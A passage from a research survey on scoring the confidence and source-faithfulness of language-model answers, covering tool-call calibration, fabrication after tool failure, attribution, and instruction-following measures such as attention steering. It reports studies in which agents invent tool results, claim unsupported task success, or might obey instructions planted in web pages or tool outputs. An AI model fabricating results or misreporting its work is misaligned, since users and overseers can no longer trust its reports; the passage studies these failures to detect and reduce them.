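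Subramani and colleagues tested three small Llama models on 750 synthetic requests involving 50 tools. Besides calibration error, they measured the benefit of using the confidence to decide whether to make a call. A correct call earns 1 point, no call earns 0, and a wrong call costs $c$ points. If $p$ is the chance that the call is correct, making it is worthwhile when

$$p-(1-p)c>0, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

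If a wrong call loses 9 points, for example because it deletes a user's files, the model should make the call only when $p$ is above 0.9. The table shows the average points per request. "Recalibrated probability" is the token probability adjusted to match how often similar values were right in the training data.

| Model | Confidence score | Calibration error | Points, wrong call costs 1 | Points, wrong call costs 9 |
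|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Token probability | 0.184 | 0.015 | −0.323 |
| | Recalibrated probability | 0.041 | 0.033 | 0.000 |
| | MICE | 0.040 | 0.100 | 0.024 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Token probability | 0.229 | −0.129 | −0.579 |
| | Recalibrated probability | 0.050 | 0.017 | 0.000 |
| | MICE | 0.032 | 0.072 | 0.023 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Token probability | 0.312 | −0.209 | −1.528 |
| | Recalibrated probability | 0.036 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
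| | MICE | 0.041 | 0.071 | 0.013 |

Recalibration removed most of the calibration error without using the intermediate layers. MICE was more useful for deciding which calls to make, although the gains were small when mistakes were heavily penalized, and one of them wasn't statistically significant. On tools missing from its training data, MICE did no better than recalibrated probability.

MICE doesn't check whether the call is based on the request. A model could settle early on "Venus Williams" and keep it through every later layer. The test was also narrow because it used one dataset and counted a call as correct only if it exactly matched the reference.

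### Confidence after the result

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) examined how different tools affect the confidence a model states in its answer. They compared Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct without a tool, when prompted to use one, and after reinforcement learning to use it. The table gives the model's average stated confidence on questions it got wrong in all three settings.

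| Tool | Questions | No tool | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | NQ | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| | HotpotQA | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| Code interpreter | AIME 2024 | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| | AIME 2025 | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| | MATH-500 | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues suggest this is because a faulty program often produces an error message, but a search returns pages whether or not they answer the question.

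That explanation is plausible, but the experiment tested search on factual questions and code on maths, so the type of question could account for some of the difference. Confidence on the maths questions also started at about 0.97, so it had little room to rise. Even after training with code, the model was 87% to 89% confident in its wrong answers.

Xuan and colleagues then trained models to report better confidence $q$, on a scale from 0 to 1. One reward was $1-(1-q)^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one, which gives zero to any answer with no stated confidence, right or wrong. Calibration improved greatly, but the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on NQ was only 22.3%, compared with 43.1% after ordinary search training. Their preferred reward gives every right answer at least 1 point and no wrong answer more than 0. It reduced calibration error from 0.528 to 0.303 and raised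 accuracy slightly, to 45.5%. But the reward depends on whether the answer is true, so it doesn't directly teach a model to check whether the result supports the answer.

### Results that are wrong or missing

Tools can return plausible errors, and models often accept them. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) corrupted the output of a web search, a code interpreter and a second language model. On average, the 14 models they tested adopted the corrupted output more than a third of the time for each tool, and 68.0% of the time for web search. Some models questioned a result in their reasoning, or even stated the correct answer there.

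*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) compares tool use with a matched condition in which the agent gets no feedback from the tool. Persistently misleading results could make agents do worse than with no feedback. An answer can therefore depend on a tool's output and be worse as a result, as with misleading documents.

A tool can also fail to return a usable value. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash questions that it could answer only with a tool, all about fictional records, and made every tool call fail. They counted a response as dishonest if it presented an unsupported value without a warning or gave a false reason for having no answer. The table shows the rates when the prompt told the model to base its answer on the tool's result.

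| Failure | Status reported by the tool | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| Value redacted | OK | 45.3% |
| Value corrupted | OK | 23.3% |
| Information out of date | OK | 18.6% |
| Required field missing | OK | 14.0% |
| Empty result | OK | 8.1% |
| Output cut off | OK | 3.5% |
| Server error | Error | 0.0% |
| Timeout | Error | 0.0% |

The model reported the failure honestly when the tool's status said "error", but it was much less reliable when the status said "ok".

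The definition of a dishonest response covers both inventing a value and repeating a corrupted one, which a source-aware score would probably treat differently. If a tool returns a bank balance as "#Zx!!", the model might invent a balance of $4,182.30 or say that the balance is "#Zx!!". The second answer copies the source, so it could have high attention, high probability and a large Δ, and still be useless. The published rates combine both cases, so some of the 45.3% for redacted values may be responses that repeated the word "REDACTED", which would mislead few people.

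Adding an instruction to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before answering reduced the overall rate from 14.10% to 0.87%. This fix is simple and appears effective, but every result in the benchmark was unusable, so the test couldn't show how often the instruction makes a model reject a good result.

Similar problems occur with more realistic tools. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on tasks with real files and databases, and injected faults into 2,100 runs. Depending on the agent, 6% to 26% of runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact. The overall rate fell from 17.3% to 10.8% when a separate monitor checked the agents' work against structured tool outputs and sent corrections.

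### Tracing content from tools to the answer

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Atomic Information Flow*, compare the text of the answer with the text of the tool outputs, without using the answering model's probabilities or attention. A language model splits each tool output into "atoms", which are short statements that make sense on their own. It splits the answer in the same way, then matches each of the answer's atoms to the tool atoms that support it. If $A_R$ is the set of atoms in the answer and $A_{R,T}$ is the subset with a match in some tool's output, then

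$$\text{groundedness}=\frac{|A_{R,T}|}{|A_R|}$$

In the order example, the tool's atoms are "the price is 17.50" and "the quantity is 3". The answer has one atom, "the total is 52.50". The method allows several tool atoms to support one answer atom, so the matching model could link the total to both values, which would give a groundedness of 1. It might do the same for a wrong total, such as 20.50, because the method has no separate step that repeats the calculation.

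Gao and colleagues tested their method on four question-answering datasets, treating each document as a tool call. They compared the sources it identified with human labels, again using F1. The baseline was a model that wrote its answer and citations together.

| Dataset | Citations written with the answer | Atomic Information Flow |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 81.9 | 82.2 |
| MS MARCO | 49.1 | 54.2 |
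| MuSiQue | 70.9 | 76.5 |
| Wiki Multihop QA | 84.5 | 78.4 |

These figures cover only questions the model answered correctly. The method was better on three datasets and worse on the fourth, so its main advantage is the detail it provides rather than better attribution. In a check of 50 HotpotQA examples, people agreed with 94% of the splits and 92% of the matches.

A match between the answer and the tool's output doesn't show that the answer depends on the tool, since the model may have given the same answer without it. The experiments don't cover calculators, databases or failed calls, where matching may be harder.

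### Confidence from checked passages

Knafou, Mottin and colleagues (2026), in *BITEM at the NTCIR-19 R2C2 Task*, describe a system that calculates confidence outside the model that writes the answer. They built it for a shared task in which teams' systems answered the same 64 questions about films and gave a confidence for each answer. (R2C2 is the name of the task, not the R2C method of rerunning searches.)

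The model searches a collection of articles and records claims, each with a quotation from a passage. A separate program, the orchestrator, checks that the quotation appears in the passage. It also uses two smaller models, one a version of MiniCheck, to check that the quotation supports the claim. An answer normally needs two passages with verified claims, or one with very strong support. The orchestrator computes the confidence from the number of such passages and from how much of the answer's wording appears in the claims. The system runs this process three or four times per question, and each run searches only passages that didn't come up in earlier runs.

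The task scores confidence by the harmonic mean of two numbers:

$$\text{HMR}=\frac{2R_OR_U}{R_O+R_U}$$

$R_U$ is the average confidence in right answers, and $R_O$ is one minus the average confidence in wrong ones. The system's best official entry answered 92.2% of the questions correctly, which ranked sixth among 25 entries. Its HMR of 0.49 ranked thirteenth because it was usually confident in its few wrong answers.

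The entry that used only the first run had an AUROC of 0.463, slightly worse than chance. It made only six mistakes, so that figure is imprecise, but 12 of its 13 answers with confidence below 50% were right. Knafou and colleagues conclude that the number of verified passages measures how much the system read rather than how well the evidence supports the answer.

Some errors arose after the evidence had passed its checks. When asked what food Hannibal Lecter is associated with, the system answered "fava beans" with 100% confidence, although its own quotation also mentioned liver and Chianti. The expected answer was "Liver with Chianti". Counting questions posed a different problem, because even if every recorded item was genuine, nothing established that the list was complete.

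Knafou and colleagues then wrote new rules based on whether separate runs reached the same answer, which raised the HMR to 0.70 and accuracy to 93.8%. They designed the rules after studying errors on the same 64 questions, so the improvement may be smaller on new ones. Still, the result suggests that agreement between runs was more informative than the number of verified passages.

### What an execution record can check

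The orchestrator works from an execution record, which lists the calls made, their arguments and what the tools returned. The system keeps this record, so a model can't add a call to it by claiming to have made one. The table shows how the order example could go wrong and what each method would probably register. These are predictions rather than test results.

| Problem | Attention to the result | Removing the result | Execution record |
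|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up order 181 | Normal | Large change | Shows the wrong order number |
| Database has the wrong price | Normal | Large change | Nothing unusual |
| Adds instead of multiplying | Normal | Large change | A program can catch it if it has the right formula |
| Price is missing and the model invents one | Unclear | Probably a small change | Shows that the price is missing |
| Makes no call | Nothing to measure | Nothing to remove | Shows that there was no call |
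| Recalls the right total and ignores the result | Unclear | Small change | Nothing unusual |

An execution record is better than a source-removal test for finding missing calls, wrong arguments and failed results. The test can estimate whether the result affected the answer, which the record can't, but neither can establish that the database is right.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a disaster-relief task in which the instructions required the agent to check supplies with a particular tool that the researchers had removed. One agent invented results without making any call. LookBack's formula would be undefined in such a case, because $A_t$ is zero when there are no source tokens, and zero has no logarithm.

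A broad claim such as "I've completed the task" is harder to check against a record. *MCAIR* (2026) defines an agent as unfaithful if its final report claims success that the record doesn't support. An agent that uses a different method can still be faithful if it clearly says so. A program can easily look up an order number in a log, but deciding whether an agent disclosed enough may require a person or another model.

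Cho and colleagues didn't test LookBack on tool outputs. MICE combines token probabilities with internal states, but it scores the tool call rather than the result and doesn't use attention.

Tool outputs would suit a source-swap test because a program can change one value and calculate the new right answer. If the price becomes 18.50, a good score should rank 55.50 above 52.50, and a developer could produce thousands of such pairs automatically. The test should also include failed calls, where the best candidate answer is something like "I couldn't retrieve the price". That answer copies nothing from the result, so LookBack might rank it below one that repeats a corrupted value.

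## Can following an instruction be scored in the same way?

Cho and colleagues also propose scoring answers by whether they draw on an instruction. Being faithful to an instruction means following it, and an answer can do that and still be false. If someone asks for the capital of Australia in one word, "Sydney" follows the instruction even though it is false. The true answer "The capital is Canberra" doesn't, because it is four words long.

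*Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) separates following an instruction from answering correctly with a measure called instructional accuracy. It counts an answer as valid if it is the type of answer the instruction asked for, even if it is wrong. A source-aware score for instructions would have to estimate something similar.

### Four kinds of instruction

Attention to an instruction could mean different things depending on what the instruction requires. The table gives expectations based on how attention works, not measurements.

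| Kind | Example | When an obedient answer might attend to it | How a disobedient answer could look the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required content | End the letter with a given phrase and nothing else | While writing the phrase | It adds a full stop |
| Format | Reply in German | Mostly at the start | It slips into English later |
| Limit on the whole answer | Use fewer than fifty words | Perhaps near the end, or throughout | It miscounts |
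| Prohibition | Use no commas | Wherever a comma would be natural | It attends to the rule and writes a comma anyway |

Instructions that require specific content are the most similar to copying from a document. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe a case in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to end a cover letter with an exact phrase but broke the rule by adding a full stop. Attention would be little help here, because copying the phrase takes the same attention with or without the full stop. Source attention is also the same for both options at the step where the model either adds the full stop or ends the letter.

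When an instruction sets a format, such as answering in German, the first few words make more German likely, so the model may need to attend to the instruction less as it goes on. LookBack would then give the later words little weight, so a slip into English near the end might hardly affect the score.

A fifty-word limit applies to the whole answer, and an answer can break it even if the fifty-first word is a good one. LookBack adds up scores for individual tokens, so it has no natural way to detect that the answer is too long.

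Prohibitions can reverse the expected pattern. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, Claude had to repeat the request and then write a hotel advertisement, without using commas. One version copied a sentence of the request that contained a comma. Claude probably attended closely to the instructions at that step, but copying the comma broke one of them.

### Ordinary confidence is a poor guide

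In *Do LLMs estimate uncertainty well in instruction-following?*, Heo, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested whether existing uncertainty scores can separate responses that followed the instructions from those that didn't. They started with IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts whose constraints a program can check. The AUROCs were close to 0.5, so the scores were barely better than guessing.

A response may be improbable because it is long or because the task is difficult, which could hide a useful signal of whether it obeys the instruction. Heo and colleagues therefore built a test that reduced the influence of length and task quality. One version had obvious violations and the other had subtler, more realistic ones. A small classifier trained on the model's internal states reached an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.79 on the obvious violations, but stayed below 0.60 on the subtle ones.

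Semantic entropy is a poor fit for this problem because it groups answers by meaning. "It opened in 1931" and its German translation have the same meaning, but only the translation follows an instruction to reply in German. Ten poems can have ten different meanings and all follow an instruction to avoid commas.

### Signals before the answer

*Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?* (Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues, 2024) used a linear classifier to predict, from the model's internal state before it began to answer, whether the response would comply. The classifier's AUROC was 0.74 to 0.88 on new tasks when the training data included the same types of instruction, but it was close to chance on new types of instruction.

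So what the classifier learned about one type of instruction didn't carry over to others. This makes sense if including a keyword and keeping to a word limit depend on different processes in the model. It also suggests that a single score may not work for all four types.

The researchers also pushed the model's internal state along the direction the classifier had found. Compliance rose by 2 to 6 percentage points, which suggests the direction has some influence on the response.

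Like BICR, such a classifier gives one estimate per prompt, so the estimate can't distinguish between answers sampled from the same prompt. A system could still use it to decide whether to reword the prompt or take more samples.

*Representations in Motion* (2026) also connects internal states with compliance. It reports that a pattern in how the states change from layer to layer is weaker in models that follow the instruction less reliably. Because this compares different models, it doesn't show whether the pattern could rank one model's answers.

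### Attention to constraints during reasoning

Li and colleagues measured attention to instructions directly to learn why models often follow instructions less well when asked to reason step by step first. They report that reasoning lowered accuracy on IFEval for 13 of 14 models. Accuracy fell 16.2 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 75.2% to 59.0%, but only 0.4 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

They used GPT-4o to find the words in each prompt that state a constraint. If $C$ is the set of those tokens, constraint attention at step $t$ is

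$$\bar\alpha_t=\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{k\in C}a_{t,k}^{(\ell,h)}$$

This is LookBack's $A_t$ divided by the number of constraint tokens, a constant that wouldn't change the ranking of answers to one prompt.

Li and colleagues averaged constraint attention over the final answer, excluding the reasoning, and compared answers given after reasoning with direct answers. Constraint attention was usually lower after reasoning. On average, it dropped more when reasoning hurt compliance than when it helped, especially in the early and middle layers.

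Some of the overall drop may occur simply because attention is divided among more tokens. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over a 100-token prompt, so that each token gets 0.01. If the model then writes 300 tokens of reasoning and the head still spreads its attention evenly, each token gets 0.0025, a fall of 75%. The added length is less likely to explain the difference between the two groups, because Li and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between the length of the reasoning and its effect on compliance.

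The attention results come from two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They are averages over groups of answers, with no AUROC, so they don't show how often attention would identify the better of two answers. Reasoning also changes many things about a response at once. Attention might fall because the model is already failing to plan for the constraint, in which case lower attention would result from the failure rather than cause it.

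### Raising attention on purpose

A better test of cause is to change the attention and see whether compliance changes too. Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, did this with a method called SpotLight. The user marks the instructions in the prompt. Whenever a head gives them less than a target share $\psi_{\text{target}}$ of its attention, SpotLight multiplies their weights by $\psi_{\text{target}}/\psi$, where $\psi$ is the current share, and rescales all the weights to sum to one. The new share is

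$$\psi_{\text{new}}=\frac{\psi_{\text{target}}}{\psi_{\text{target}}+1-\psi}$$

With the target of 0.10 that they used throughout, a head that gave the instructions 0.02 would now give them 0.093. A head already above the target doesn't change.

In one demonstration, a user asked Qwen2.5-7B about investments while the model was under instructions to avoid that subject and use the word "blue". Without steering, the model gave the instructions little attention and discussed Bitcoin and Ethereum. With SpotLight, it followed both instructions. When the attention target was extremely high, the output became incoherent.

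SpotLight improved all seven models on IFEval, raising the average share of individual instructions followed from 55% to 62%. PASTA, an earlier method that adds a fixed bias to selected heads, reached 56%. Over five-turn conversations, accuracy fell by an average of 18.2% without steering and 9.3% with it.

However, the IFEval baseline was oddly low. Llama-3.1-70B followed 57% of the instructions before steering and 64% after it, while Li and colleagues measured 85.6% for the same model without steering. This may be because Venkateswaran and Contractor had another model rewrite the prompts to separate the instructions from the task. If the rewriting made the instructions harder to follow, some of SpotLight's gain may only make up for that.

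The effect also depended on the type of instruction. On ComplexBench, a benchmark of more complicated requests, SpotLight helped most with structure, such as templates and output formats. It helped somewhat with topic and tone and a little with wording, but it didn't help with general qualities such as being supportive.

*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) presents a simpler method, InstABoost, which multiplies attention to the instructions by a constant factor in every head. On 15 tasks, it matched or beat other steering methods and ordinary prompting.

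These experiments are stronger evidence than the averages from Li and colleagues because the model and the prompt's wording stay the same while the attention changes. If compliance improves, the extra attention must have caused it, directly or through its effects on later computation. Training results fit with this, though less directly. *MulDimIF* (2025) used reinforcement learning on 7,906 instructions with many constraints, and attributes the gains mainly to changes in the model's attention modules. Those modules also determine what information an attention head passes on, so the attention weights may not have increased.

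But steering can work even if source attention is not a good score. With SpotLight applied, every head gives the instructions at least 0.091 of its attention at every step. The models still broke 38% of the instructions on average, so that much attention does not ensure compliance.

SpotLight also changes attention while the model reads the prompt, so some of its benefit may come from information about the instructions that later prompt tokens store before the answer begins. But LookBack measures attention only during the answer. The incoherent output is another problem, since LookBack's token score always rises with attention, even when more attention makes the output worse.

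Finally, we may learn little about the small natural differences among answers to one prompt from a change that helps on average. If the instruction receives between 0.030 and 0.032 of the attention in each of 25 answers, the largest difference in $\log A_t$ is 0.06. With $\alpha=0.25$, that shifts a token's score by less than 0.02.

### Comparing probabilities with and without the instruction

A source-removal test can be more informative than attention for some instructions. Suppose the instruction "use no commas" lowers the probability of a comma after a certain word from 0.40 to 0.05. If an answer contains that comma, the step contributes $\log(0.05/0.40)=-2.08$ to the answer's Δ, the change in log-probability caused by the instruction. Source attention at that step can't show whether the instruction made the comma more or less likely.

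The test has more trouble with limits, as an example with invented log-probabilities shows. The instruction is to use fewer than fifty words.

| Length of answer | Log-probability with instruction | Log-probability without | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 words | −60 | −66 | 6 |
| 55 words | −70 | −74 | 4 |
| 200 words | −260 | −250 | −10 |

The instruction makes short answers more probable, including the 55-word one, which is slightly too long. Δ therefore separates both short answers from the 200-word one, but the 55-word answer still appears to follow the instruction. Averaging over tokens wouldn't help, because much of the effect is likely to be at the single step where the model ends its answer.

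An answer that follows an instruction can also have a small Δ. For example, an instruction to avoid mentioning investments barely changes the probability of an answer about gardening if the model was unlikely to mention them anyway. The answer follows the instruction without depending on it, and users usually only want the instruction followed.

### Constraints that a program can check

A program can check whether an answer meets a word limit by counting its words. IFEval has 25 types of constraint that a program can check, including word counts, keywords and punctuation. These checks need only the text of the answer, take almost no compute and don't depend on the model's confidence.

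They also make Best-of-N selection easy. A system can discard every answer that fails the check and rank the rest by another score. If each answer independently has a 60% chance of complying, five samples will include at least one compliant answer about 99% of the time. In practice, samples often share mistakes, so the figure will be lower.

Programs can still check the wrong thing. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, Claude had to write a haiku in Italian without commas. The poem had none, but the program failed the answer because the reasoning before the poem contained some. If this also happened in other cases, part of the measured harm from reasoning came from commas and extra words in the reasoning text. A program may also accept an answer that follows an instruction only literally, such as one that meets a keyword requirement by repeating the keyword at the end.

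A simple program can't check tone or helpfulness, but a model can check its own answer for them. Li and colleagues asked models to reason, answer, review the answer against every constraint and correct it if needed. On IFEval, this raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 57.7% to 74.3%, above the 63.6% it scored without reasoning. But it lowered Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's score from 40.7% to 34.9%, and it lowered most models' scores on ComplexBench.

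Cho and colleagues reported no experiment with instructions, but one would be easy to run using prompts whose answers a program can check. A developer could sample 25 answers to each IFEval prompt, use a program to label which ones comply, and measure how often selecting an answer by average log-probability, LookBack or Δ yields a compliant one. The developer should report the results separately for each kind of instruction. In a source-swap version, the developer would change "fifty words" to "one hundred words" in the prompt and score the same answers again.

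But such a score would be most useful for instructions that no program can check, such as those about tone. Success on word counts and commas wouldn't establish that the score works on tone, and the classifier's failure on new types of instruction is a reason to doubt that it would.

### When the system prompt and the user disagree

In many applications, the developer sets rules in a system prompt before the user writes anything. Suppose a library's system prompt requires the model to answer only in German, and a visitor asks for a reply in English. If both instructions count as the designated source, a reply in either language could get full credit. The developer has to decide which instruction has priority before anyone can designate the right tokens.

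Designating the whole system prompt as the source is also too broad, because it may contain dozens of rules unrelated to the question. Designating only the rule that applies would be better, although a ten-token rule will receive only a small share of attention in a long prompt.

Conditional rules are harder to score. Venkateswaran and Contractor wrote system prompts telling models to reply "I cannot answer" to requests on harmful topics and to answer everything else. An answer to a harmless question shouldn't contain that phrase, and the model may have little reason to attend to it. SpotLight produced a 28.3% increase in the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B refused harmful requests in exactly those words, and on average it slightly improved answers to harmless questions. But PASTA made two models refuse every harmless question in the same test. So attention to a rule can lead a model to apply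 it in the wrong cases.

Models can also follow text that they were only supposed to consider. In *Find the Intention of Instruction* (2024), the prompt contained several candidate instructions to choose from, and models often carried out a candidate instead of choosing one. Retrieved documents and tool outputs can also contain text that looks like an instruction. If a score designated all such text in the prompt as the source, it could reward an answer for following instructions from an untrusted web page.

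Removing each instruction in turn shows which one a reply depends on. The table uses invented probabilities for the library example. The first Δ is the effect of the system prompt's rule, and the second is the effect of the visitor's request for English.

| Reply | Both instructions | Without the rule | Without the request | Δ for the rule | Δ for the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 3.40 | −1.10 |
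| English | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.46 | 2.48 |

The English reply has the higher ordinary confidence. If the developer's rule has priority, we add the rule's Δ to each reply's log-probability, and the German reply scores higher (2.20 against −0.97). If the visitor's request has priority, we add the request's Δ instead, and the English reply scores higher (1.97 against −2.30).
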